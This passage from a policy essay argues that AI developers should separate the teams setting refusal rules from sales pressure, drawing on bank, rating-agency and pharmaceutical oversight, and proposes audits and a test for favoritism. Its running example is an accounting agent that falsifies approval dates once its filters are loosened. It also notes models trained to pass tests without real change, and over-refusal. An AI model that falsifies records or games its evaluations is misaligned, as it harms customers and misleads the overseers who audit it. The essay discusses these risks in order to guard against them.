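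*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test such arrangements. It proposes that every leading developer accept an independent supervisor with the power to stop dangerous work, and it would judge the supervisor's independence by who can fire it and "who pays the pension". It also borrows a standard from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks the software that astronauts' lives depend on. By that standard, a policy team inside the company would fall short if it relied on the product's engineers to run its tests, even if it had its own managers and budget.

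### Launches, exceptions and overrides

Before a new model launched, the policy team would certify that it had passed a set of refusal tests. The company would have to set the pass marks before anyone saw the results. Suppose the company allows the accounting agent to falsify approval dates in at most 2% of 500 test requests, and the new version does so in 30, or 6%. The launch would wait until engineers had fixed the model or someone with the authority had overruled the team. If the company hadn't set a limit beforehand, a product manager could argue that 6% was good enough for a first release.

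This would probably be the hardest rule for a company to accept, because delaying a model can cost far more than losing one contract. It would go further than OpenAI's arrangements for catastrophic risks, under which a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group, though the board can reverse their decision. To keep the policy team from controlling the whole release schedule, its power should cover only a short list of serious rules. A hold could also lapse after a week unless the board committee extended it.

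Only the policy team could grant a customer exception. Each exception would have a written record of the rule it relaxes, the work it covers, who approved it and when it expires. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar register for AI agents, in which every agent has a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date.

Keeping such a register is easy. The harder work is finding every filter, setting and hidden instruction that staff can use to loosen the model's limits for one account, and then removing their access. Support engineers would still need to fix faults at night, so they could tighten a limit or restore a default on their own, but not relax a limit.

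Rosenbacke and colleagues also offer the most detailed published proposal for recording overrides. Before the company acts, it would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The objections would have to come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome. Only the supervisor would learn who had given a warning, which would make it safer for junior staff to object, but the public would learn who had overridden it.

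The log is meant to cover large decisions, such as releasing a model, and the earlier choices that lead to them. For refusals, the company would need to define more narrowly what goes into it, since nobody can record a reason for every training example. The log could include changes to the written rules, training changes meant to alter refusals, launches that failed a test, and customer exceptions.

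A log like this takes little work to keep, but staff can avoid it by calling a change a bug fix. Internal auditors could look for these cases by comparing the log with a sample of actual changes to customers' settings. Employees who notice an unrecorded change also need somewhere to report it. Stelling and colleagues describe a channel at Anthropic for anonymously reporting breaches of the company's catastrophic-risk policy, with complaints about the officer in charge able to go to the board. A developer could extend a similar channel to cover refusal policy.

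### Where the comparison with other industries breaks down

A bank can put its analysts on a separate floor because they don't build anything the bankers sell. At an AI developer, the engineers who train the model to refuse requests are often the same people who train it to write code or keep accounts, and one training run may affect all of these abilities. The people who write the rules are much easier to separate from the product than these engineers, whose job is to build it.

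The policy team could instead control the example conversations, the instructions for grading them and the final tests, which bear most directly on refusals. Engineers would need the team's approval to change any of these, much as programmers need a colleague's approval to change shared code. Engineers also shouldn't see the final test questions, or they might train the model to pass the tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere. They would still decide how much each reward signal counts, and changing those weights can change the model's behavior without a new rule, as in the GPT-4o update. A developer therefore has to rely more on testing the finished model than on separating people when it comes to training.

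Employees' shares weaken the separation further. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, but the wealth is unevenly spread, with at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*).

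For someone with the average holding, a 1% fall in the share price means a loss of about $440,000, within the range of annual salaries OpenAI advertises for its policy staff. A rule that made the model less useful to every business might cause such a fall. Employees of a listed company can watch the price every day. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that critics expect Anthropic's listing to test its commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

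Owning shares doesn't always push policy staff toward leniency, because a scandal would also lower the share price. But it gives them no reason to worry about harm that nobody traces back to the model, and a falsified approval date could easily go unnoticed. A developer could pay them mostly in cash, or have them sell their shares on a fixed schedule and invest the money elsewhere. Some staff would probably leave for better-paid work, as star analysts did after Wall Street's reforms.

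Anthropic has tried to address the problem when it hires. According to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), it asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question may discourage a few people who mainly want the money, but candidates can easily guess which answer the company prefers.

A policy team's work is also harder to score than an analyst's forecasts. When an agent refuses to alter a date, nobody can observe the fraud this may have prevented, and the customer may have committed it anyway with another tool. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that judging people by results can distort their decisions, as with a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. A policy team judged only by the number of scandals could similarly protect itself by making agents refuse too much.

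A developer could instead have outside reviewers decide a sample of old cases without seeing the team's answers. It could also check whether free users and the largest customers got the same response to the same request. These methods can reveal favoritism and careless decisions, but they would not show that a rule was wrong if the reviewers shared the team's assumptions.

Small developers may not have enough people for separate chains of managers. A company with 30 employees might have one person who writes the refusal rules, tests the model and answers customers' complaints. Under the European code, a small company needs someone in senior management to support and monitor its work on systemic risk, but that person may also run research or product development.

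A small developer could still ban sales bonuses for that employee, keep a log and ask an outside director to hear disputes. It could also hire outside auditors at first. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Monzo, a British bank that began with a fully outsourced internal audit team and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

A developer with strict separation may also lose customers to a rival without it. But it loses a contract because of separation only when it would otherwise have given in to the customer. If it would have refused to backdate approvals anyway, the customer leaves in either case, and separation adds only the time that reviews take. The developer will be most tempted to weaken the rules when a rival's model is about as good and the rival's policy team is easier to overrule. GSK faced a similar problem when it gave up individual sales targets and most of its competitors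 kept theirs.

### Three strengths of separation

A developer could adopt these rules in stages. The mildest version would consist of pay rules and a decision log. A stronger one would add a separate reporting line to a board committee, control over exceptions, and the power to hold a launch. The strongest would move the policy team into a separate legal entity. The table shows what would happen under each version to the request to let the accounting agent backdate managers' approvals, assuming the policy team turns it down.

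| | Pay rules and decision log | Line to a board committee | Separate legal entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the policy team? | The head of product | The chief executive, with appeals to the committee | The entity's own board |
| Who can overrule it? | The head of product, in writing | The chief executive, in writing, with a copy to the committee | Nobody at the developer |
| What is the easiest way around it? | Record the change as a bug fix | Leave the fault off the list of launch tests | Cut the entity's funding or its access to the model |
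| What is the main cost? | Some staff time | Slower launches and more work for directors | A second organization, further from the engineers |

If a developer adopts only pay rules and a log, the head of the policy team can refuse the customer without losing a bonus. But the account manager can then go to the head of product, who wants to keep the contract and has the authority to grant the request. The log may make the head of product hesitate, particularly if auditors read it. But one who sincerely believes that the dates are the customer's responsibility will still sign, and the agent will start to falsify records. A developer could introduce these two measures within weeks, and the log would at least provide evidence for a later investigation.

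If the policy team has a reporting line to a board committee, the head of product can't grant the request, and the product manager no longer has access to the filter. The account manager has to persuade the chief executive, who would have to put the policy team's objection in writing and send it to directors who don't depend on the sale. Most chief executives probably wouldn't do that for one accounting customer. If a training mistake causes a later version of the model to backdate approvals, the launch tests should catch it, provided they include requests to backdate. This arrangement would fail if the directors never read what they received, so the committee needs at least one staff member who doesn't work for the chief executive.

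A separate entity would have the final say on the written rules, the exceptions and the tests, under a contract with the developer. The chief executive couldn't approve the backdating, even in writing. But a developer that disliked the entity's decisions could withhold money or access to its models, or let the contract expire. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying supervisors from a fund that all participating developers contribute to, so that no company directly pays the people who check its work. Such a fund could also support the separate entity, but only if competing developers agreed to create the fund.

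The entity's legal powers also depend on who can change them. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's founders hold a special class of shares and, together with the employees, can overrule the financially independent Long-Term Benefit Trust. Many of the people who could overrule the trustees therefore own a lot of Anthropic stock.

Another disadvantage of the separate entity is its distance from the engineers. The entity might take months to learn that the agent was also rejecting honest corrections to receipt dates, and it would have to ask another company to retrain the model. A policy team that reports to a board committee could read the training examples the same day. The committee is therefore probably the better choice for a large developer, unless the entity has secure funding and a contractual right to inspect the training. A small developer could begin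 with pay rules and a log, then add the committee once it has directors independent of its founders and investors.

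## How could outsiders check that the separation is real?

A board committee and a log of overrides protect the behavior-policy team only if the company uses them as promised, and outsiders can't normally see whether it does. Banks, rating agencies and drug companies all had to let outsiders check, and those outsiders were fairly good at confirming that a company had the right rules but much worse at finding out how people got around them. AI developers are easier to check in one respect, because an auditor can put the same request to a model thousands of times and compare the answers that different customers get.

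### How outsiders checked the other industries

Each bank in the 2003 Wall Street settlement had to hire an independent monitor. Under Addendum A, the bank paid the monitor, but five regulators had to find the choice acceptable, and the bank couldn't dismiss the monitor without written approval from the SEC's staff. The monitor also couldn't take other work from the bank for three years afterward, which removed one reason to go easy on the bank. The bank could object that a recommendation was impractical, but if the bank and the monitor couldn't agree, the SEC's staff decided.

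The monitors read the banks' policies, inspected their offices and interviewed staff. GAO reviewed the monitors' reports and found that every monitor had judged the procedures effective but also recommended improvements. Each monitor conducted a single review, at a time the bank knew in advance. The next check came five years after the settlement, when each bank had to certify its own compliance, and all of them had done so by August 2008.

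Good procedures didn't guarantee fair ratings. The study of affiliation bias found that longer-serving analysts at these banks still favored clients in the same years. The monitors weren't necessarily wrong, because their job was to check the procedures, not the ratings. Two monitors acknowledged that physical separation had limits, though their reports suggest it reminded analysts and bankers not to talk to each other.

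The self-regulator FINRA also inspected the banks. From 2005 to 2010 it carried out 36 inspections that covered the settlement and found problems in eight. Only three of the eight involved the separation itself. At one bank, for example, the oversight committee hadn't reviewed changes to ratings before publication. One bank told examiners about another problem, the long failure of its message barrier. As the scandal receded, FINRA's inspections under the weaker industry-wide rules fell from 221 in 2005 to 65 in 2010.

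Rating agencies face more regular checks. SEC staff must examine every registered agency at least once a year, and the SEC (2025) lists eight subjects that each examination must cover, including conflicts of interest, governance, the handling of complaints, and the agency's policies on where its former staff go to work. The staff also use tips from outsiders to decide where to look. Each agency's chief executive must sign a yearly report on its internal controls. The law requires the SEC to publish a summary of the main examination findings each year, and *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the latest, from April 2026.

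These examinations can detect failures of separation. Carrier Management (2013) reported that SEC examiners found that four smaller agencies had failed to separate their analytical and business divisions. But the SEC didn't name them, so investors couldn't tell whose ratings to distrust. The examiners also found that all the large agencies and six smaller ones had kept inadequate records of their rating decisions, a serious weakness because examiners depend on those records.

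The SEC can't regulate credit ratings or rating methods, so its staff don't assess the quality of either. A credit rating agency could therefore pass their review with a lenient method, as long as its procedures were well run.

Drug companies that settle fraud cases usually have to hire an independent review organization, typically an accounting or consulting firm. The reviewers examine the company's written rules and then test samples of what its staff did. The samples matter more, because Parke-Davis's written rules for its medical liaisons would have looked acceptable. Records like GSK's database of doctors' questions make this testing possible. But the reviews last only as long as the agreement that requires them, which at GSK was about five years.

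### Messages outside the records

Almost all of these checks assume that the company has kept a record of what its staff said. In September 2024 the SEC found that S&P employees, including senior ones, had been discussing ratings by text message and on WhatsApp since at least January 2020. S&P's rules prohibited business texts, but until August 2023 they didn't specify which messaging services staff could use. The company monitored its official email and chat systems, but not the phones staff used for these messages.

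The SEC asked for messages from a sample of employees and found that most of those employees had discussed ratings this way. In 2021 a senior director exchanged many messages with several clients about rating committee meetings and S&P's criteria. In 2022 a managing director and an associate director exchanged reactions to what colleagues had said in rating committees. An agency makes its decisions in these committees, so an examiner would want to read conversations like these.

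The SEC didn't find that any of the messages changed a rating or came from sales staff. But it concluded that S&P had probably deprived it of evidence in several examinations and investigations, so earlier examiners may have viewed the company too favorably. S&P admitted the facts and paid $20 million, eight times what it had paid over the 2017 mortgage deal. RTTNews' *SEC Fines Moody's, S&P, Other Credit Rating Agencies Over Recordkeeping Failures* reports that six agencies, including Moody's, acknowledged breaking the record-keeping rules.

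An account manager at an AI developer could text an engineer, "Can you sort out the date thing before Friday?" If the engineer then switches off the accounting agent's filter without recording it in the override log, an auditor who reads only the log will wrongly conclude that nobody asked for an exception.

S&P has begun testing software that records messages on employees' phones, including personal ones. An AI developer could do the same, but the software might also reveal which employees had contacted a journalist or a regulator. Having an outside auditor hold the messages and search only those between sales and policy staff would be safer. The developer should also check that it punishes senior staff as readily as junior staff for using private channels, which the SEC ordered S&P's compliance consultant to examine at S&P.

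### Fewer penalties in 2026

An outside check also needs consequences, and these depend partly on who runs the regulator. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions for the year that ended in September. That was 22% fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. The fall was much steeper for public companies and their subsidiaries, a group that includes S&P and Moody's. Researchers counted a drop from 56 actions to 16, the fewest since their records began in fiscal 2010, according to Randall's (2026) *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*.

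The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that such counts "are not the only or most telling measures" of enforcement. He is right, because a regulator can inflate them with trivial cases, and they don't show how it treats rating agencies in particular. But part of the improvement on Wall Street may have come from banks' fear of being caught again, so the same rules may restrain companies less if they come to expect fewer penalties. No public company admitted guilt in these cases in 2026, either. Admissions help outsiders because they settle what happened, as S&P's did in 2024.

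The separation shouldn't depend on how willing one regulator is to enforce it. If an auditor publishes at least a summary of its findings, customers, investors and journalists can react to a bad result even when the regulator doesn't.

### Which evidence is hardest to fake?

| Evidence | How a developer could make it look better | What an auditor could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Organization chart | Change people's titles but not who directs their work | Accounts from team members of who sets their weekly tasks |
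| Pay plan | Reward cooperative staff with discretionary shares or promotions | Payroll, share awards and several years of promotions |
| Override log | Record a loosened limit as a bug fix, or not at all | The automatic history of changes to customers' settings |
| Interviews | Choose or coach the people who speak | Private interviews with staff the auditor picks, and with people who have left |
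| The model's behavior | Prepare the accounts or requests it expects the auditor to test | Unannounced tests on accounts the auditor picks from billing records |

An organization chart is the easiest evidence to fake because it can be accurate and still mislead, as Parke-Davis's would have. A pay plan is somewhat better evidence because payroll records show what people received, though they rarely show why one person got a larger share award than another.

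An override log is reliable only if people fill it in honestly. The history of a customer's settings is harder to alter because the software records it automatically. An engineer who wanted to hide a change would have to tamper with that history as well as leave the change out of the log. Auditors can compare the two records and ask about any loosened filter that appears in the history but not in the log.

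Interviews can reveal pressure that no document records, such as a threat made over lunch to cut a team's budget. A company would also struggle to coach 30 people so well that their accounts agree on every detail. But staff may keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares, and a disappointed employee may see commercial motives that weren't there. Auditors should treat interviews as a guide to which records or settings to examine, not as proof.

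The model's behavior across many accounts is the hardest evidence to fake, because the developer would have to hide the very change the customer wanted. But outsiders can't determine motive from behavior alone. A model that helps a large customer falsify records may do so because a salesperson asked for it, an engineer made a mistake, or the customer's instructions confused the model.

### A test for favoritism

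The affiliation-bias study compared different analysts' ratings of the same stock. An auditor could adapt this method by sending the model the same requests under the settings for large accounts, small accounts and no particular customer. If sales staff win exceptions for large customers, the model should refuse fewer requests under those customers' settings.

Suppose the auditor chooses 20 large and 20 small customers that use the accounting agent, all with contracts up for renewal. It writes 400 requests to falsify records, such as changing the date of a manager's approval, and 400 honest ones, such as entering the March date on a late receipt. It runs all 800 requests three months before each renewal and again a month after. The results below are invented.

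| Falsification requests refused | Before renewal | After renewal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 96% | 95% | −1 point |
| 20 small accounts | 95% | 94% | −1 point |
| 20 large accounts | 94% | 82% | −12 points |

Refusals fell by 12 points for large accounts, but by one point for small accounts and under the default settings. A model update that affected everyone may explain the one-point fall, which leaves 11 points unexplained.

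The auditor should then look at each large account separately. The average refusal rate could be 82% because all 20 customers' models became a little more lenient, or because 17 still refused 93% of the requests and three refused only 20%. The second pattern would suggest that someone had switched off a filter for three customers. With 400 requests, chance would rarely move one account's result by more than about four points, so it couldn't explain a fall that large. If the log has no approved exceptions for those three, the auditor can ask who changed their settings and who had spoken to the account manager.

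The honest requests help rule out an innocent explanation. Large customers often get more help from engineers, who may have corrected over-refusal for them sooner. If they did, refusals of honest requests should fall while refusals of falsification requests stay about the same. If the model instead refuses fewer requests to falsify records but no fewer honest requests to correct receipts, the change is hard to defend as a correction of over-refusal.

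Several other things could distort the result. Businesses write their own instructions for the model, and badly worded ones could make it more compliant without any help from the developer, so the auditor should run the test with and without them. Large customers may stay on an older version of the model, so the auditor should compare accounts that use the same version. Some customers will have exceptions that the policy team properly approved, and the auditor should analyze those customers separately.

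The timing of the tests also matters. A salesperson has most reason to offer looser limits while the customer is still deciding, so the limits may change months before the renewal. An auditor who ran the first test after that change would get two equally lenient results and conclude that nothing had changed. Monthly tests would be safer than one test before the renewal and one after.

The test would also miss the most serious kind of commercial influence. If a sales target led the developer to loosen the default rule for everybody, refusal rates in all three groups might fall from about 95% to 82%, with no difference between them. The affiliation-bias study could also miss a bias that most analysts shared. The auditor should therefore also track the default refusal rate over time and compare it with the written policy. The auditor could then ask the policy team to explain any large change.

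An auditor who compares how a developer treats different customers only has to decide whether the developer applies its refusal rules equally, not how strict those rules should be. A government regulator could therefore use this test without any power to set refusal policy.

Outsiders can run only part of this test on their own, because they can buy ordinary accounts but can't pose as a bank that has used the model for two years. To let an auditor test large customers' settings, the developer would have to copy those settings into a separate environment, which would also keep the auditor from altering real accounts. The auditor would need to pick the customers from billing records and confirm that the copies matched the live settings. It should also add new requests to the old ones in each round, since the developer could train its model on any requests it had seen. The auditor probably couldn't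 test classified government systems, because even Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

### What an AI auditor would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for outside audits. It calls for independent experts to verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, using unpublished company information. The auditors would examine the company as a whole, including how it makes safety decisions, and could interview staff and see governance records and training processes. They would cover risks including deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, data theft, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

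If a developer claimed that its sales staff had no influence on its refusal policy, an audit of this kind could test the claim. Confidence in the result would depend on the audit's level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues define four levels and place today's best practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and their conclusions are mostly limited to one particular system. At the next level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess the organization more broadly. Checking a reporting line or an override log would require at least this second level.

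At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither that level nor the one below it is feasible yet. An auditor today could therefore catch a developer that had carelessly let a few exceptions past its policy team, but might miss exceptions that the developer was taking care to hide.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that audit findings should expire when the facts behind them change. They recommend periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, fresh reviews after a major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of settings. Automatic monitoring suits customer exceptions particularly well, because an auditor who inspects the accounting agent in March can't know whether a product manager will switch off its filter in April.

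Payment is the weakest point of any such scheme. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as a rating agency that wants to keep a borrower's business. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

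The banks paid their monitors too, but needed the SEC's permission to dismiss them. A developer that hires an auditor voluntarily can usually decline to renew the contract. It could give up some of that freedom by signing for several years and requiring its board committee to publicly explain any decision to end the contract early.

### What the state laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices and its use of outside assessors. But the law doesn't specify who should manage the staff carrying out the framework, how the company should pay them, or whether sales staff may contact them.

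SB 53 also doesn't cover most refusal policy. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer's framework could include a refusal rule on biological weapons, but it would not include a rule on the dates of expense approvals.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028. Both laws broadly follow California's approach, so they are unlikely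 to bring ordinary refusal rules or the policy team's reporting line under outside control.

A developer could still use these laws to make a promise of separation more credible. If its published framework said that nobody with a sales target may direct the staff who set refusal rules on dangerous subjects, SB 53 would require it to follow that rule or change the framework openly. An Illinois auditor might also check whether it complied. Taking on a legal risk that competitors had avoided would make the developer's promise easier to believe, but that risk would probably deter most developers from making it.

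### Employees as a source

An employee who sees a salesperson bypass the policy team may be the only person able to report it. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous way to report internally. A support engineer who noticed that someone had loosened the accounting agent's limits would probably not qualify, given the engineer's job and the kind of harm. The developer would have to protect such employees voluntarily, for instance by promising in employment contracts that anyone may report an unrecorded exception to the outside auditor.

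A promise like that may not reassure employees who can't tell what the company will treat as a breach of confidence. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

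The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In their open letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

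Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals at OpenAI, because the investigation's evidence isn't public. A developer has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them even when talking to a respectable evaluator. Nobody has suggested that the dispute was about refusal policy or sales. But the dismissals could make audits at OpenAI less effective, because employees who don't know which conversations with outsiders might end their careers have good reason to say as little as possible.

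A developer could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an audit begins, on what staff may tell the auditor and through which channels. The auditor would choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. The SEC required S&P to report any discipline for breaking the rules on messages. A developer could likewise be required to tell its auditor and board committee before dismissing anyone who had spoken to the auditor in the past year. It could still dismiss someone for leaking secrets, but it would have to show its evidence to people who knew what the employee had told the auditor.
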